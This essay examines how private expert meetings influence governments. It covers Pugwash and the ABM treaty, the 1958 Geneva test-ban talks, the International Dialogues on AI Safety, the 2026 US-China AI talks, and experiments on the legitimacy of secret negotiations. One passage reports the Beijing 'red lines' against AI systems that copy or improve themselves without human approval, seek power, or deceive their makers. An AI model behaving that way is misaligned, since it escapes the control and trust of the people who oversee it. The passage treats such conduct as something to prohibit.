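An anti-ballistic missile destroys an incoming missile. Many Soviet scientists at first saw no reason to limit a weapon that sounds so harmless, but American scientists had come to think it was dangerous for two reasons, which a simplified example can show.

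Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 60% of the victim's missiles, leaving 400 to fire back. If the prospect of 300 missiles landing is enough to deter anyone from attacking, neither country has a reason to strike first.

If each country also has interceptors that can stop 300 missiles, a country that has been attacked still has 400 left, but only 100 get through, which is no longer enough to deter. If the same country had fired first, 700 would have got through. In a crisis, each government knows that far more of its missiles would get through before an attack than after one, and that the other government knows this too, so both are under pressure to fire first.

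Each country can restore deterrence by building more missiles. To land 300 after an attack, it needs 600 missiles to survive, and if 40% survive, it must have 1,500 in all. So 300 interceptors on one side lead the other to build 500 more missiles. The first country may then want more interceptors.

The part about striking first was especially hard to explain in Moscow. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to forestall an American attack by firing first in a crisis, so they would see no obvious flaw in a weapon that rewarded striking first.

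### From American scientists to Soviet leaders

In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic to it. Accounts of his views differ, but two Americans who had met him before and after those meetings thought they were the reason for the change. This change is the best-documented step in the story, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista assembled the evidence for it in his book *Unarmed Forces*.

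Some of the Soviet participants knew members of the country's leadership, and so did their superiors in the scientific establishment, whom political leaders greatly respected. The small group that made the decisions leading to the treaty included the prime minister, a commission on arms control and Leonid Brezhnev. The scientists had opportunities to reach these people, but very little direct evidence survives that they used those opportunities to argue against missile defence.

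At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement reached political leaders in Moscow. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group on disarmament. The Soviet government later used the American scientists' reasoning in public and in private messages to Washington. The reasoning may have persuaded Soviet leaders, or they may only have learned how to talk to Americans.

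Soviet participants claimed more influence for Pugwash. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a draft memorandum of September 1972 from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet scientist in Pugwash. According to the memorandum, Pugwash proposals contributed to six agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. It said the meetings were valuable because knowledgeable people could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible. But the memorandum was meant for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and scientists who wanted to keep going to conferences had good reason to make them sound useful.

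### How strong the evidence is

The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base, far too few to protect a whole country. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each. A later case study, which relies heavily on *Unarmed Forces*, identifies six parts of the claim that Pugwash helped bring about the treaty.

| Claim about Pugwash | Support | Main reason |
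|---|---|---|
| It produced new policy ideas | None | American scientists had developed the argument before they brought it to the meetings |
| It changed participants' views | Strong | Witnesses saw the head of the Soviet delegation change his mind |
| Their views would not have changed otherwise | Weak | Some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and reflection |
| Participants influenced their governments | Weak | They had access to leaders, but there is little record of what they said |
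| It shared information and built relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | Scientists came to trust each other, though officials probably did not |
| It advanced solutions that both sides could accept | Weak | The treaty matched the scientists' argument, but leaders had other motives for signing |

The main rival explanation is that Soviet leaders were ready to give up missile defence anyway. Their own projects had gone badly, and their technical advisers may all have concluded that no system would work well enough to matter. Brezhnev and the prime minister wanted an arms control agreement of some kind to improve relations with the United States. If they thought missile defence was useless, they could get an agreement by limiting it and lose little.

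Evangelista accepts that there were other causes. The two countries had reached rough parity in nuclear forces, so neither had to accept a permanent disadvantage. The arms race was also expensive, especially for the Soviet economy. In 1960 Brezhnev's predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, said that "missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them". And even if Soviet leaders needed to hear the argument against missile defence, American officials were also making it before and during the negotiations.

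*Unarmed Forces* argues that none of these motives was enough without the scientists, because Soviet leaders were still too optimistic about missile defence to give it up for the sake of better relations. The case study considers this about as likely as the rival explanation, so its conclusion that Track II diplomacy "can have very large effects" seems too confident. A safer conclusion is that Pugwash changed the minds of some well-placed people, who may then have helped push their leaders towards a decision those leaders already had reasons to make.

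The treaty proved durable, lasting until the United States withdrew in 2002, but it probably prevented little. Neither country was close to building a nationwide defence in 1972, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly afterwards. The larger benefit was probably political, because the two governments had shown they could discuss nuclear strategy in the same terms, which made later agreements easier.

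### Pugwash and cooperation between states

Chen's *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime* examines whether Pugwash made cooperation more likely in general, which a single treaty cannot show. It uses archival records of about 5,000 scientists who attended Pugwash meetings between 1957 and 2007. Its network has two layers. One links states that shared nuclear agreements, and the other links scientists who attended Pugwash meetings together. Each scientist is also linked to a state.

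The pattern of interest is a square with two linked states at the top and one scientist from each at the bottom, also linked. If scientific and official cooperation had nothing to do with each other, some squares would still form by chance. Chen therefore used a model in which the probability of a network Y is

Pr(Y) = exp(θ·x(Y)) / κ

Here x(Y) counts patterns in the network, θ gives each pattern a weight, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive weight on the square means that it occurs more often than expected from the other patterns, which include whether two states are in the same region, how much they trade and whether they have nuclear weapons.

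Chen divided the 50 years into five periods and found the squares unusually common in four of them. This suggests a connection but does not show that scientists caused the agreements. Chen argues that influence ran in both directions, since governments limited what their scientists could do. When relations improved, a government might sign a treaty and also let more physicists travel.

From 1985 to 1999, the effect came from states with open political systems. Chen takes this as evidence that scientists have influence by passing information to officials, which is easier in an open system. This seems to conflict with the 1972 case, where the closed Soviet system supposedly helped. According to Evangelista, Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership because leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. Both could be true, since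 open systems may give more scientists a hearing while a closed one lets only a few speak to the people who decide.

### What Pugwash had that other meetings may lack

The Soviet participants had connections near the top of their government. They met the same Americans repeatedly, and the head of their delegation was persuaded only after extra meetings. They were also pressing for a limit when their leaders wanted an agreement and had begun to doubt the weapon. A meeting that lacks any of these conditions can still produce a good text, but the Pugwash case gives little reason to expect that governments will act on it.

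Scientists who hope to repeat this between the United States and China have some disadvantages. Evangelista points out that the Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, whereas China's is strong and growing, so cost may do less to encourage restraint. Scientists who had contacts on the other side were valuable in the Soviet case because such contacts were rare, but Americans and Chinese meet often. He also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could act on scientific advice that the security establishment opposed. Disputes over trade, the South China Sea or human rights could easily derail talks about anything else.

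### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest recent counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto signed those from Beijing and Venice. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

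In Beijing the participants agreed on "red lines". According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these would prohibit systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive the people who made them. Their statement from Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), asked states to set up an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, model registration, contingency plans and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger action).

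Developers of the most capable systems would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system was safe, and let independent auditors examine it. The statement also called for research into ways to check the claims of developers and other states, such as mechanisms built into AI chips. States could deny market access to those who did not comply. These demands are much more specific than those most closed meetings produce, perhaps because most signatories were scientists whom the rules would not bind directly.

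Smaller groups have met for longer. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Chinese participants in such work share Rouhana's worry. A podcast from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, includes a segment on whether Track II dialogue is "merely talking", followed by one on the importance of shared terminology.

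### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks had a poor record. Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement and announced no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broken down over unrelated disputes.

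After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments announced a new dialogue. The American aim at that point was fairly narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", as Semafor reported. When Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

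Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

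Some of this resembles what the scientists asked for in Venice.

| Venice statement, 2024 | Official talks, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and contingency plans, coordinated by an international body | A direct channel between two governments for serious incidents |
| Compulsory testing, safety cases and independent audits | An exchange of good practice on testing before release |
| Registration of models and agreed tripwires | No commitment reported |
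| Large international funds for research on verification | No commitment reported |
| No mention of military decisions | Human involvement in major military operations |

### Similar wording and actual influence

The resemblance is weak evidence that the dialogues influenced the talks, because the governments could have got these ideas from many other places. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for crises in 1963, so a diplomat might propose a channel for AI incidents without having read anything from Venice. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That is a more obvious source for the Shenzhen agreement than a statement that does not discuss military decisions.

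Bayes' rule shows how much a resemblance should count as evidence of influence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the dialogues influenced the talks. She also thinks an incident channel had a 90% chance of appearing if they did and a 60% chance if they did not. Its appearance should raise her estimate only to about 27%. If the governments had instead adopted an unusual proposal, such as tripwires, with a 20% chance of appearing with influence and a 2% chance without it, her estimate should rise to about 71%. The two governments have so far agreed on the parts of the Venice statement that other people were most likely to suggest.

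Shared vocabulary can mislead too. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". That was the Trump administration's own preferred phrase, and *Urgent* (2026), the announcement of the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". The reported agreement on a term may therefore not be a success for people who had worked on common terms.

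Evidence of influence would look more like the 1964 story, in which witnesses knew who had changed his mind and whom he had met. A participant's memo to an official or an official's account of where a proposal came from would also help. No such evidence has become public for the International Dialogues, but that does not show that they failed.

Chinese experts argued for official talks before the talks resumed. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival at Davos in January 2026, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre criticised the idea of an "AI race" around the time of Trump's visit in May. But the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was also describing AI safety as a concern China shared with the United States. The experts may have helped persuade the leadership, or they may have felt free to speak because the leadership had already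 decided.

Scientists on both sides are still asking for more than their governments have accepted. In October, Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported a new appeal for international enforcement, which goes well beyond a channel for reporting incidents. The Venice statement had also asked governments to keep safety work separate from their wider competition over AI. Bessent said the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. But in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted those limits among the main threats to improving relations.

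## How governments and legislatures accept or reject what experts agreed

Scientists who persuade a president or a foreign minister have seldom persuaded everyone whose approval is needed. A president may need votes in a legislature, and even a dictator may need the support of generals and party colleagues. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains with people at home who can reject the result.

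Putnam uses "ratification" for any approval an agreement needs at home, formal or informal. The US Senate's two-thirds vote on a treaty is a formal example. Informal ratification fails if, for example, a government accepts spending cuts in return for a loan and the trade unions refuse to cooperate. A constituency's win-set is the set of agreements it would approve in a yes-or-no vote. People at home cannot amend the text without reopening the negotiation, so they must choose between it and no agreement, even if they would have preferred a different one.

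An agreement can then fail in two ways. In voluntary defection, a party that could keep its promise chooses to break it, like the company in the earlier example that secretly trains a larger model. In involuntary defection, a negotiator wants to keep the promise but cannot get the agreement ratified. Inspections and penalties may discourage voluntary defection, but they do not help a negotiator win ratification.

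### A gap that experts may not see

Suppose experts from countries A and B are drafting limits on a technology, and every possible text has a strictness between 0 (no limits) and 10 (a complete ban). A's legislature would ratify anything from 0 to 5, and B's anything from 4 to 10, so only a text between 4 and 5 can pass both.

The experts from A would themselves accept anything from 2 to 7, and those from B anything from 3 to 9. They settle on 6, which B's legislature ratifies and A's rejects. The experts could have agreed on anything from 3 to 7, but only a quarter of that range would have been acceptable to both legislatures.

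Privacy helps the experts agree. In public, A's experts would hesitate to go above 5 because their legislators would object at once. That hesitation might end the talks or steer them towards a text that could pass. In private, no legislator objects, so the experts can easily mistake their own flexibility for their country's.

Negotiators could ask each other what their legislatures would accept, but the answers may be unreliable. A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that could be ratified at home, is useful in bargaining because a negotiator can say that she would love to agree but could never get the proposal through. American officials warned Panama several times that a new treaty on the Panama Canal would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Even when such warnings are true, they are hard to distinguish from bluffs. Putnam points out that failed ratification depends on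 this uncertainty, since negotiators who knew the win-sets exactly would never propose a text that was bound to lose.

Win-sets can also change during a negotiation. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the American, German and Japanese leaders each promised a policy that a powerful minority in their own government already wanted. Pressure from abroad helped those minorities win at home, and the three governments carried out nearly everything they had promised. An expert agreement may similarly give officials who already favour a limit a better argument for it.

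### The Geneva experts, 1958

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how a win-set can change after experts have agreed. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to determine whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. Unlike the scientists at Pugwash, they were sent by their governments, but the meeting was still largely closed. When a member of parliament asked about its progress, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, declined to go beyond the agreed communiqués (Hansard, 1958).

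Sound, radio signals or radioactive debris can reveal explosions in the air or the sea. An underground explosion is harder to identify because, to a distant instrument, its tremor looks much like a small earthquake. The experts relied on the first movement of the ground to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Several stations must record this movement clearly to show the difference, so identifying smaller explosions takes a denser network.

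The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of underground explosions of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, would take about 650. The Western side then suggested aiming to reliably identify explosions of five kilotons, and the two sides agreed on 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like explosions of five kilotons or more, and that inspectors might have to visit the sites.

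The choice of five kilotons was partly political, because it depended on how large a secret test each country could tolerate missing. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, found that the American scientists had no instructions on this. James Fisk, who led the Western panel, tried desperately to learn whether Washington considered the risk acceptable, but got no answer. The two sides settled the matter after three informal, unrecorded meetings. Many of the Western scientists seem not to have realised at first that diplomats would negotiate from their conclusions.

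Privacy helped the scientists learn about each other. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later declassified, Herbert Scoville recalled that many American delegates arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a system it could evade. By the end, every Western representative he asked thought otherwise. The Soviet scientists pushed for a more sensitive system than the West wanted, and accepted foreign staff at control posts, foreign observers on some flights over Soviet territory and the principle of inspection.

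President Eisenhower welcomed the report, stressing that the Soviet experts had agreed with it, and offered to negotiate a suspension of tests on that basis. According to an October 1958 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials argued instead that governments no longer had to agree on inspections before stopping tests, because the experts had found monitoring feasible. But the experts had called it feasible "with certain capabilities and limitations".

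### New evidence undoes the agreement

The experts had used a single American test, Rainier, to estimate the strength of underground signals. In October 1958 the United States carried out two larger underground tests, which showed that scientists had overestimated Rainier's signal. They had averaged the readings from stations that recorded it and disregarded three nearby stations that had not detected it.

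Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a weaker signal from explosions meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for them. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that the number of doubtful events at five kilotons or above would be at least ten times the experts' estimate. The Soviet delegate, Semen Tsarapkin, refused to reopen the technical discussion. He argued that new information would always turn up and that political negotiations needed a fixed starting point.

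Tsarapkin's position was reasonable, since diplomats could hardly restart the talks after every experiment. But Jacobson and Stein note that a scientist can correct a mistake in a paper far more easily than governments can correct one in a document they have agreed on. The figure of 170 to 180 control posts remained the basis of the talks for three years.

A second problem came from people who wanted the agreement to fail. Edward Teller, a physicist who distrusted the Soviet Union and opposed a test ban, asked colleagues to look for ways to cheat on one. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity would muffle its signal by a factor of several hundred. At a factor of 300, a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a 1-kiloton one. Hans Bethe had told the Geneva experts that such muffling was impossible, but he accepted that the new theory was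 broadly correct.

Teller's motives do not make the calculation wrong, but digging such a cavity for a big explosion would have been a huge job. The US government kept the theory secret for most of 1959, so opponents of a ban had to argue in public from the earthquake data, even when the cavities worried them more. Supporters could not respond to the theory because they had not heard it.

The Geneva text had not changed, but it was now even further from what many American officials and members of Congress would accept. Meanwhile, both sides informally refrained from testing until the Soviet Union openly resumed in the autumn of 1961. No treaty forbade this, but it was close to voluntary defection. "Once bitten, twice shy," a British delegate said the following year. The resumption had made Western governments unwilling to rely on another unchecked promise.

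### Black boxes and the number of inspections

In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested using sealed automatic instruments, soon nicknamed "black boxes", to get round the dispute over inspections. The boxes would record tremors inside each country without foreign staff. The scientists thought this would give an international commission enough data that it would need "very few on-site inspections".

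This idea reached governments, and its path there is better documented than that of most ideas from unofficial meetings. According to Hansard (1962), Macmillan told Parliament in November that it deserved careful consideration, but that it would take a very large number of boxes to make much difference, and that someone might tamper with them. In December the Soviet government offered to accept three boxes on its territory, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, mentioned Pugwash in a letter to President Kennedy.

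Each government adopted the part it liked. The Soviet Union at first presented the boxes as a replacement for inspections. According to a written answer in Hansard, the British government replied that the boxes might help but could not remove the need for some inspections. Kennedy pointed out to Khrushchev that none of the three American scientists was a seismologist and that all had acted as private citizens. The dispute then returned to how many times a year inspectors could visit the Soviet Union.

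| Period | Soviet offer per year | American demand per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Soviet offer lapsed in November 1961 | Up to 3 | 12 to 20 |
| Early November 1962 | None | 8 to 10 |
| Late December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| January 1963 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10, perhaps slightly fewer |

The difference between three inspections and ten mattered for catching a secret test. By 1962 better research had lowered the American estimate of unidentified events in the Soviet Union to between 50 and 75 a year. If there were 60, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 23% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 61% chance with ten. In practice they would have used intelligence to choose better, but they might also have visited a test site and found nothing.

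Unofficial conversations had made the gap between the two sides look smaller than it was. In October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met Yevgeni Fedorov, who had led the Soviet panel in Geneva and whom he knew from Pugwash. To get negotiations moving again, Wiesner said he was confident the United States would lower its figure if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections. Soviet officials later maintained that he had said two or three inspections would open the way to a treaty. They also claimed that an American ambassador had mentioned two to four, which the ambassador denied.

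Khrushchev later told the American journalist Norman Cousins that he had assured his Council of Ministers that three inspections would be enough for a deal, and that the council had agreed. When Washington still asked for eight to ten, he felt betrayed. He thought he could not ask the council to accept more, because opponents at home and in China would say the West would only raise its demands again. This is his own account, and a leader who has refused to compromise has an obvious reason to blame his colleagues. If it is roughly true, he used up his influence at home because of a misunderstood private remark.

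Kennedy had less room to compromise on inspections than Khrushchev may have supposed. In January 1963 Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman, attacked the idea of accepting only three and wanted the president to return to the 1958 terms, which apparently meant 20 inspections. Some Republicans' earlier silence had been a poor guide to what Congress would ratify. They had kept quiet because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse any American offer, and they began to organise once a deal looked possible.

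Even a compromise on the number of inspections might not have been enough for an agreement. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet negotiators would not discuss how inspectors would work until the West accepted their figure, which made many American officials doubt that further bargaining over the number would help.

### The treaties of 1963 and 1996

In the summer of 1963 the three nuclear powers agreed on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It needed no inspectors because each country could watch for violations with its own instruments. The US Senate approved it that September by 80 votes to 19.

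The treaty had limited value for arms control. Both sides could keep developing weapons by testing underground, and after many tests in 1962 they seemed to be losing interest in testing above ground, where they had less and less to learn. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both leaders more interested in better relations. The Soviet Union had rejected much the same treaty in August 1962, so its later acceptance came from a change in its leaders' priorities rather than a new proposal.

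The black boxes seem unlikely to have influenced the treaty, although British Pugwash credits the London meeting with doing so. The boxes were meant to detect underground tests, and the treaty succeeded by leaving those tests out. The Western governments had also put forward their draft of a partial ban on 27 August 1962, before the scientists met in London. The boxes may still have helped to restart talks.

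A comprehensive nuclear test ban opened for signature in 1996, and President Clinton signed it. By October 1999 he knew he lacked the two-thirds majority he needed in the Senate and asked for a postponement, but the Senate voted anyway, with 48 in favour and 51 against. Opponents argued that small or muffled tests might escape detection, much as Teller had in 1959, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons.

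The defeat was a clear failure of ratification, and it has helped keep the treaty from coming into force. Yet the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume after the vote. A country can therefore follow an agreement it has refused to ratify, although a later president faces fewer obstacles to resuming tests than if the treaty had been ratified.

### Does public pressure make politicians listen?

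Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist with long experience of arms control, told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged (*The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, 2025). His first example is the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1954, radioactive dust from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Later, a survey in St. Louis looked for radioactive strontium in baby teeth, and people around the world began to oppose testing.

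The terms of the treaty support von Hippel, who calls it an environmental treaty. It dealt with fallout, which frightened people, but let the arms race continue through underground testing. He makes a similar argument about missile defence, where Congress began to listen to scientific critics after the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities.

Von Hippel's other examples are also successes, so they cannot show how often an engaged public fails to get its way. Public opposition to testing was already widespread when the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961. Khrushchev ignored Andrei Sakharov, one of his own bomb designers, who pleaded for fewer large tests. In 1999, polls found that most Americans favoured the comprehensive test ban, but few seem to have cared enough to make senators afraid to vote against it. That fits von Hippel's claim if "engaged" means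 ready to act, although by then testing had moved underground and fallout from it no longer got into people's milk.

Politicians also have to choose which scientists to listen to. The politicians who turned against the Geneva system in 1959 were following scientific advice, some of it from Teller. Public pressure probably helps most when it makes a limit popular with the people who have to ratify it and the scientists who support that limit can answer the technical objections. In 1963, leaving out underground tests removed the hardest objection.

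### Endorsing a report without recommendations

Experts might try to avoid the problem by asking governments to accept only a statement of the evidence. The second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, comes close to this. More than 100 experts contributed, and it makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any particular approach to regulation (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

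Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition. Almost any government would seem able to win domestic approval for such a report, because accepting it commits nobody to a limit. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, and the previous year's edition had named the Department of Commerce. They gave no public reason for declining. They may have objected to the findings, or the administration may have wanted fewer international commitments, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

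The United States had not promised to endorse the report, so this was neither kind of defection. The Geneva experts' experience suggests one reason a government might hesitate to endorse a purely technical document. Their report was supposed to be technical, but within weeks both sides were citing it to support their negotiating positions. A government that endorses a finding that a risk is serious may later have to explain why it has done nothing about the risk.

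The refusal did not stop other people from using the report, as the writers of the updated Singapore Consensus did three months later.

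## How outsiders judge a decision made behind closed doors

A senator can study an agreement before voting on it, but most of the people it will affect learn only that some specialists met in private and reached it. Real cases are a poor guide to whether people think less of an agreement because it was made in private, since organisers tend to close meetings on the most contentious subjects. People who dislike the agreement may be reacting to the subject rather than the privacy.

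Political scientists avoid this problem with vignette experiments, in which everyone reads about the same decision but is randomly assigned to read that the meeting was open or that it was closed. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference in their opinions should come from the wording. These experiments measure only perceived legitimacy.

### Explaining a decision afterwards

Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam published one of the most useful of these experiments in 2014. Upper secondary students read about a school conference where student and teacher representatives met the principal to set rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on formal complaints against teachers. The readers then rated how fair the procedure had been. An earlier draft paper, *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin 2010), describes the five versions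 of the account and the statistically significant differences.

| What the students read | How fair they thought the procedure was |
|---|---|
| Closed meeting, decision announced without reasons | Less fair than every other version |
| Closed meeting, representatives explained their reasons afterwards | In between |
| Open meeting that students could watch by webcam, no extract | In between |
| The same, with an extract showing threats and hard bargaining | In between |
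| The same, with an extract showing respectful, reasoned argument | Fairer than both closed versions and the webcam without an extract |

Transparency of reasons means explaining a decision without opening the discussion, while transparency of process means letting outsiders see the discussion. In this experiment, giving reasons alone did about as well as showing the meeting by webcam. Opening the meeting did better only when students saw the representatives listening to each other. *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, the working-paper version of the 2014 article, concludes that decision-makers can gain significantly in legitimacy by carefully explaining what they decided in private.

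This is encouraging for organisers of expert meetings, who lose little by publishing their reasons. They cannot count on a respectful debate in front of an audience, because people who know they are being watched may start reading out prepared speeches, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee did. Outsiders may also misread what they see. De Fine Licht and Naurin mention British surgeons who opposed cameras in operating theatres because patients might lose faith in them if they learned that they worked to loud rock music, which the surgeons may play to stay alert for eight hours. An audience at Asilomar might have reacted similarly to seeing five organisers write the statement overnight.

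Watching a decision being made can also frustrate people who have no power over it. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which people who could speak but had little influence reacted worse than people who could not speak at all.

The school differed importantly from an expert meeting because the students had representatives in the room. Someone living next to a laboratory may be less satisfied with an explanation from scientists whom nobody in the neighbourhood chose. The students were also judging whether the procedure was fair, and it is easier to accept a procedure as fair than to obey a rule one dislikes.

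Other evidence on giving reasons is mixed. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* reports that people in Finland trusted a citizens' panel on climate more after reading its recommendations and the reasons for them. But in another experiment, on euthanasia, giving arguments for a decision did not make it more legitimate, and may have widened the gap between people who got the result they wanted and those who did not. One explanation may be that reasons give opponents more to disagree with.

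### Decisions about life and health

People seem to find some decisions harder to accept when they can see how those decisions were made. In one of de Fine Licht's experiments, citizens read that health authorities would stop paying for in vitro fertilisation and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some versions also said whether doctors or politicians had made the decision, and whether they had first consulted a citizens' panel. Participants who read only what the decision was trusted the health-care institutions most afterwards.

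De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with the idea of a "taboo trade-off", a comparison between things that people feel nobody should compare, such as a life and a sum of money. Health authorities must make such trade-offs because their budgets are limited. Citizens may accept this in general but still be disturbed to watch an official make one.

De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, tested the idea on 1,032 people. Some read about a local authority that closed a library to fund a non-profit group. Others read about one that built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers, a choice that implicitly weighed money against people's safety. In different versions of each story, the authority showed no openness, gave its reasons afterwards, or used an open process.

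According to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), an open process helped people accept the library decision even when they disagreed with it, but did not have this effect for the road decision. People were less inclined to protest the road decision if they had only received reasons afterwards. Neither the summary nor the article's abstract gives the size of these differences. In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box*, a thesis based on five experiments, De Fine Licht similarly concludes that giving reasons alone can work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or better.

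Expert agreements on dangerous technologies nearly always involve this kind of trade-off. The Asilomar participants, for example, decided how much risk of infection other people should run so that research could resume. If the road experiment is a good guide, a live broadcast of their debate might have alarmed viewers more than a careful explanation the next day.

But this is a poor argument for hiding the trade-off. A person disturbed to learn that scientists weighed her safety against their research may have good reason to be. Keeping her ignorant might raise perceived legitimacy without improving normative legitimacy, and the effect would probably last only until she found out.

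### The cost of a reputation for secrecy

In 2015 and 2016 large protests broke out in Europe against a trade agreement the European Union was negotiating with the United States and a similar one with Canada. The crowds were unusually mixed and included many people from countries that economists expected to benefit. Protesters often complained about secrecy. Even elected members of the European Parliament could see many of the documents only in a secure reading room in Brussels. Such complaints could help defeat an agreement, as in 2012, when the Parliament rejected one on counterfeit goods partly because negotiators had drafted it in secret.

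Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, tried to measure how much secrecy itself had contributed. The German media had already criticised the real talks so heavily that people's answers to a question about them would also have reflected everything else they had heard. Juhl and Hilpert therefore invented a deal between the European Union and Australia and described it to 2,575 people in a representative German panel in July 2017.

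Half the participants read about a trade agreement and half about an environmental one, each with one likely benefit and one possible harm. Within each half, a third read nothing about the negotiations. Another third read that the public had full access to information at every step and that all proposals went online immediately. The last third read that the public had no access and that the results went online only at the end. Everyone then rated the agreement on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The table gives the estimated share who chose one of the three favourable ratings.

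| What people read about the negotiations | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| Open throughout | 56% | 76% |
| Secret until the end | 36% | 57% |

An agreement negotiated in secret was about 20 percentage points less popular than an identical one negotiated in the open. Averaged over both subjects, secrecy lowered approval by about 16 points relative to openness or no information about the procedure. Organisers who say nothing about their procedure may therefore lose little approval at first, at least on a popular subject, but lose much more when a newspaper reports that the meeting was closed.

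Juhl and Hilpert suggest that people rate secret agreements lower because nobody could warn about a bad clause while it could still be removed. If so, even people who expected to gain should rate them lower, and they did. Secrecy lowered the average rating on the six-point scale by 0.36 points among people who said they benefited from globalisation, and by 0.44 among the rest. Skilled workers and graduates reacted about twice as strongly as people with less training, so an organiser may be wrong to expect educated readers to be more understanding about closed doors.

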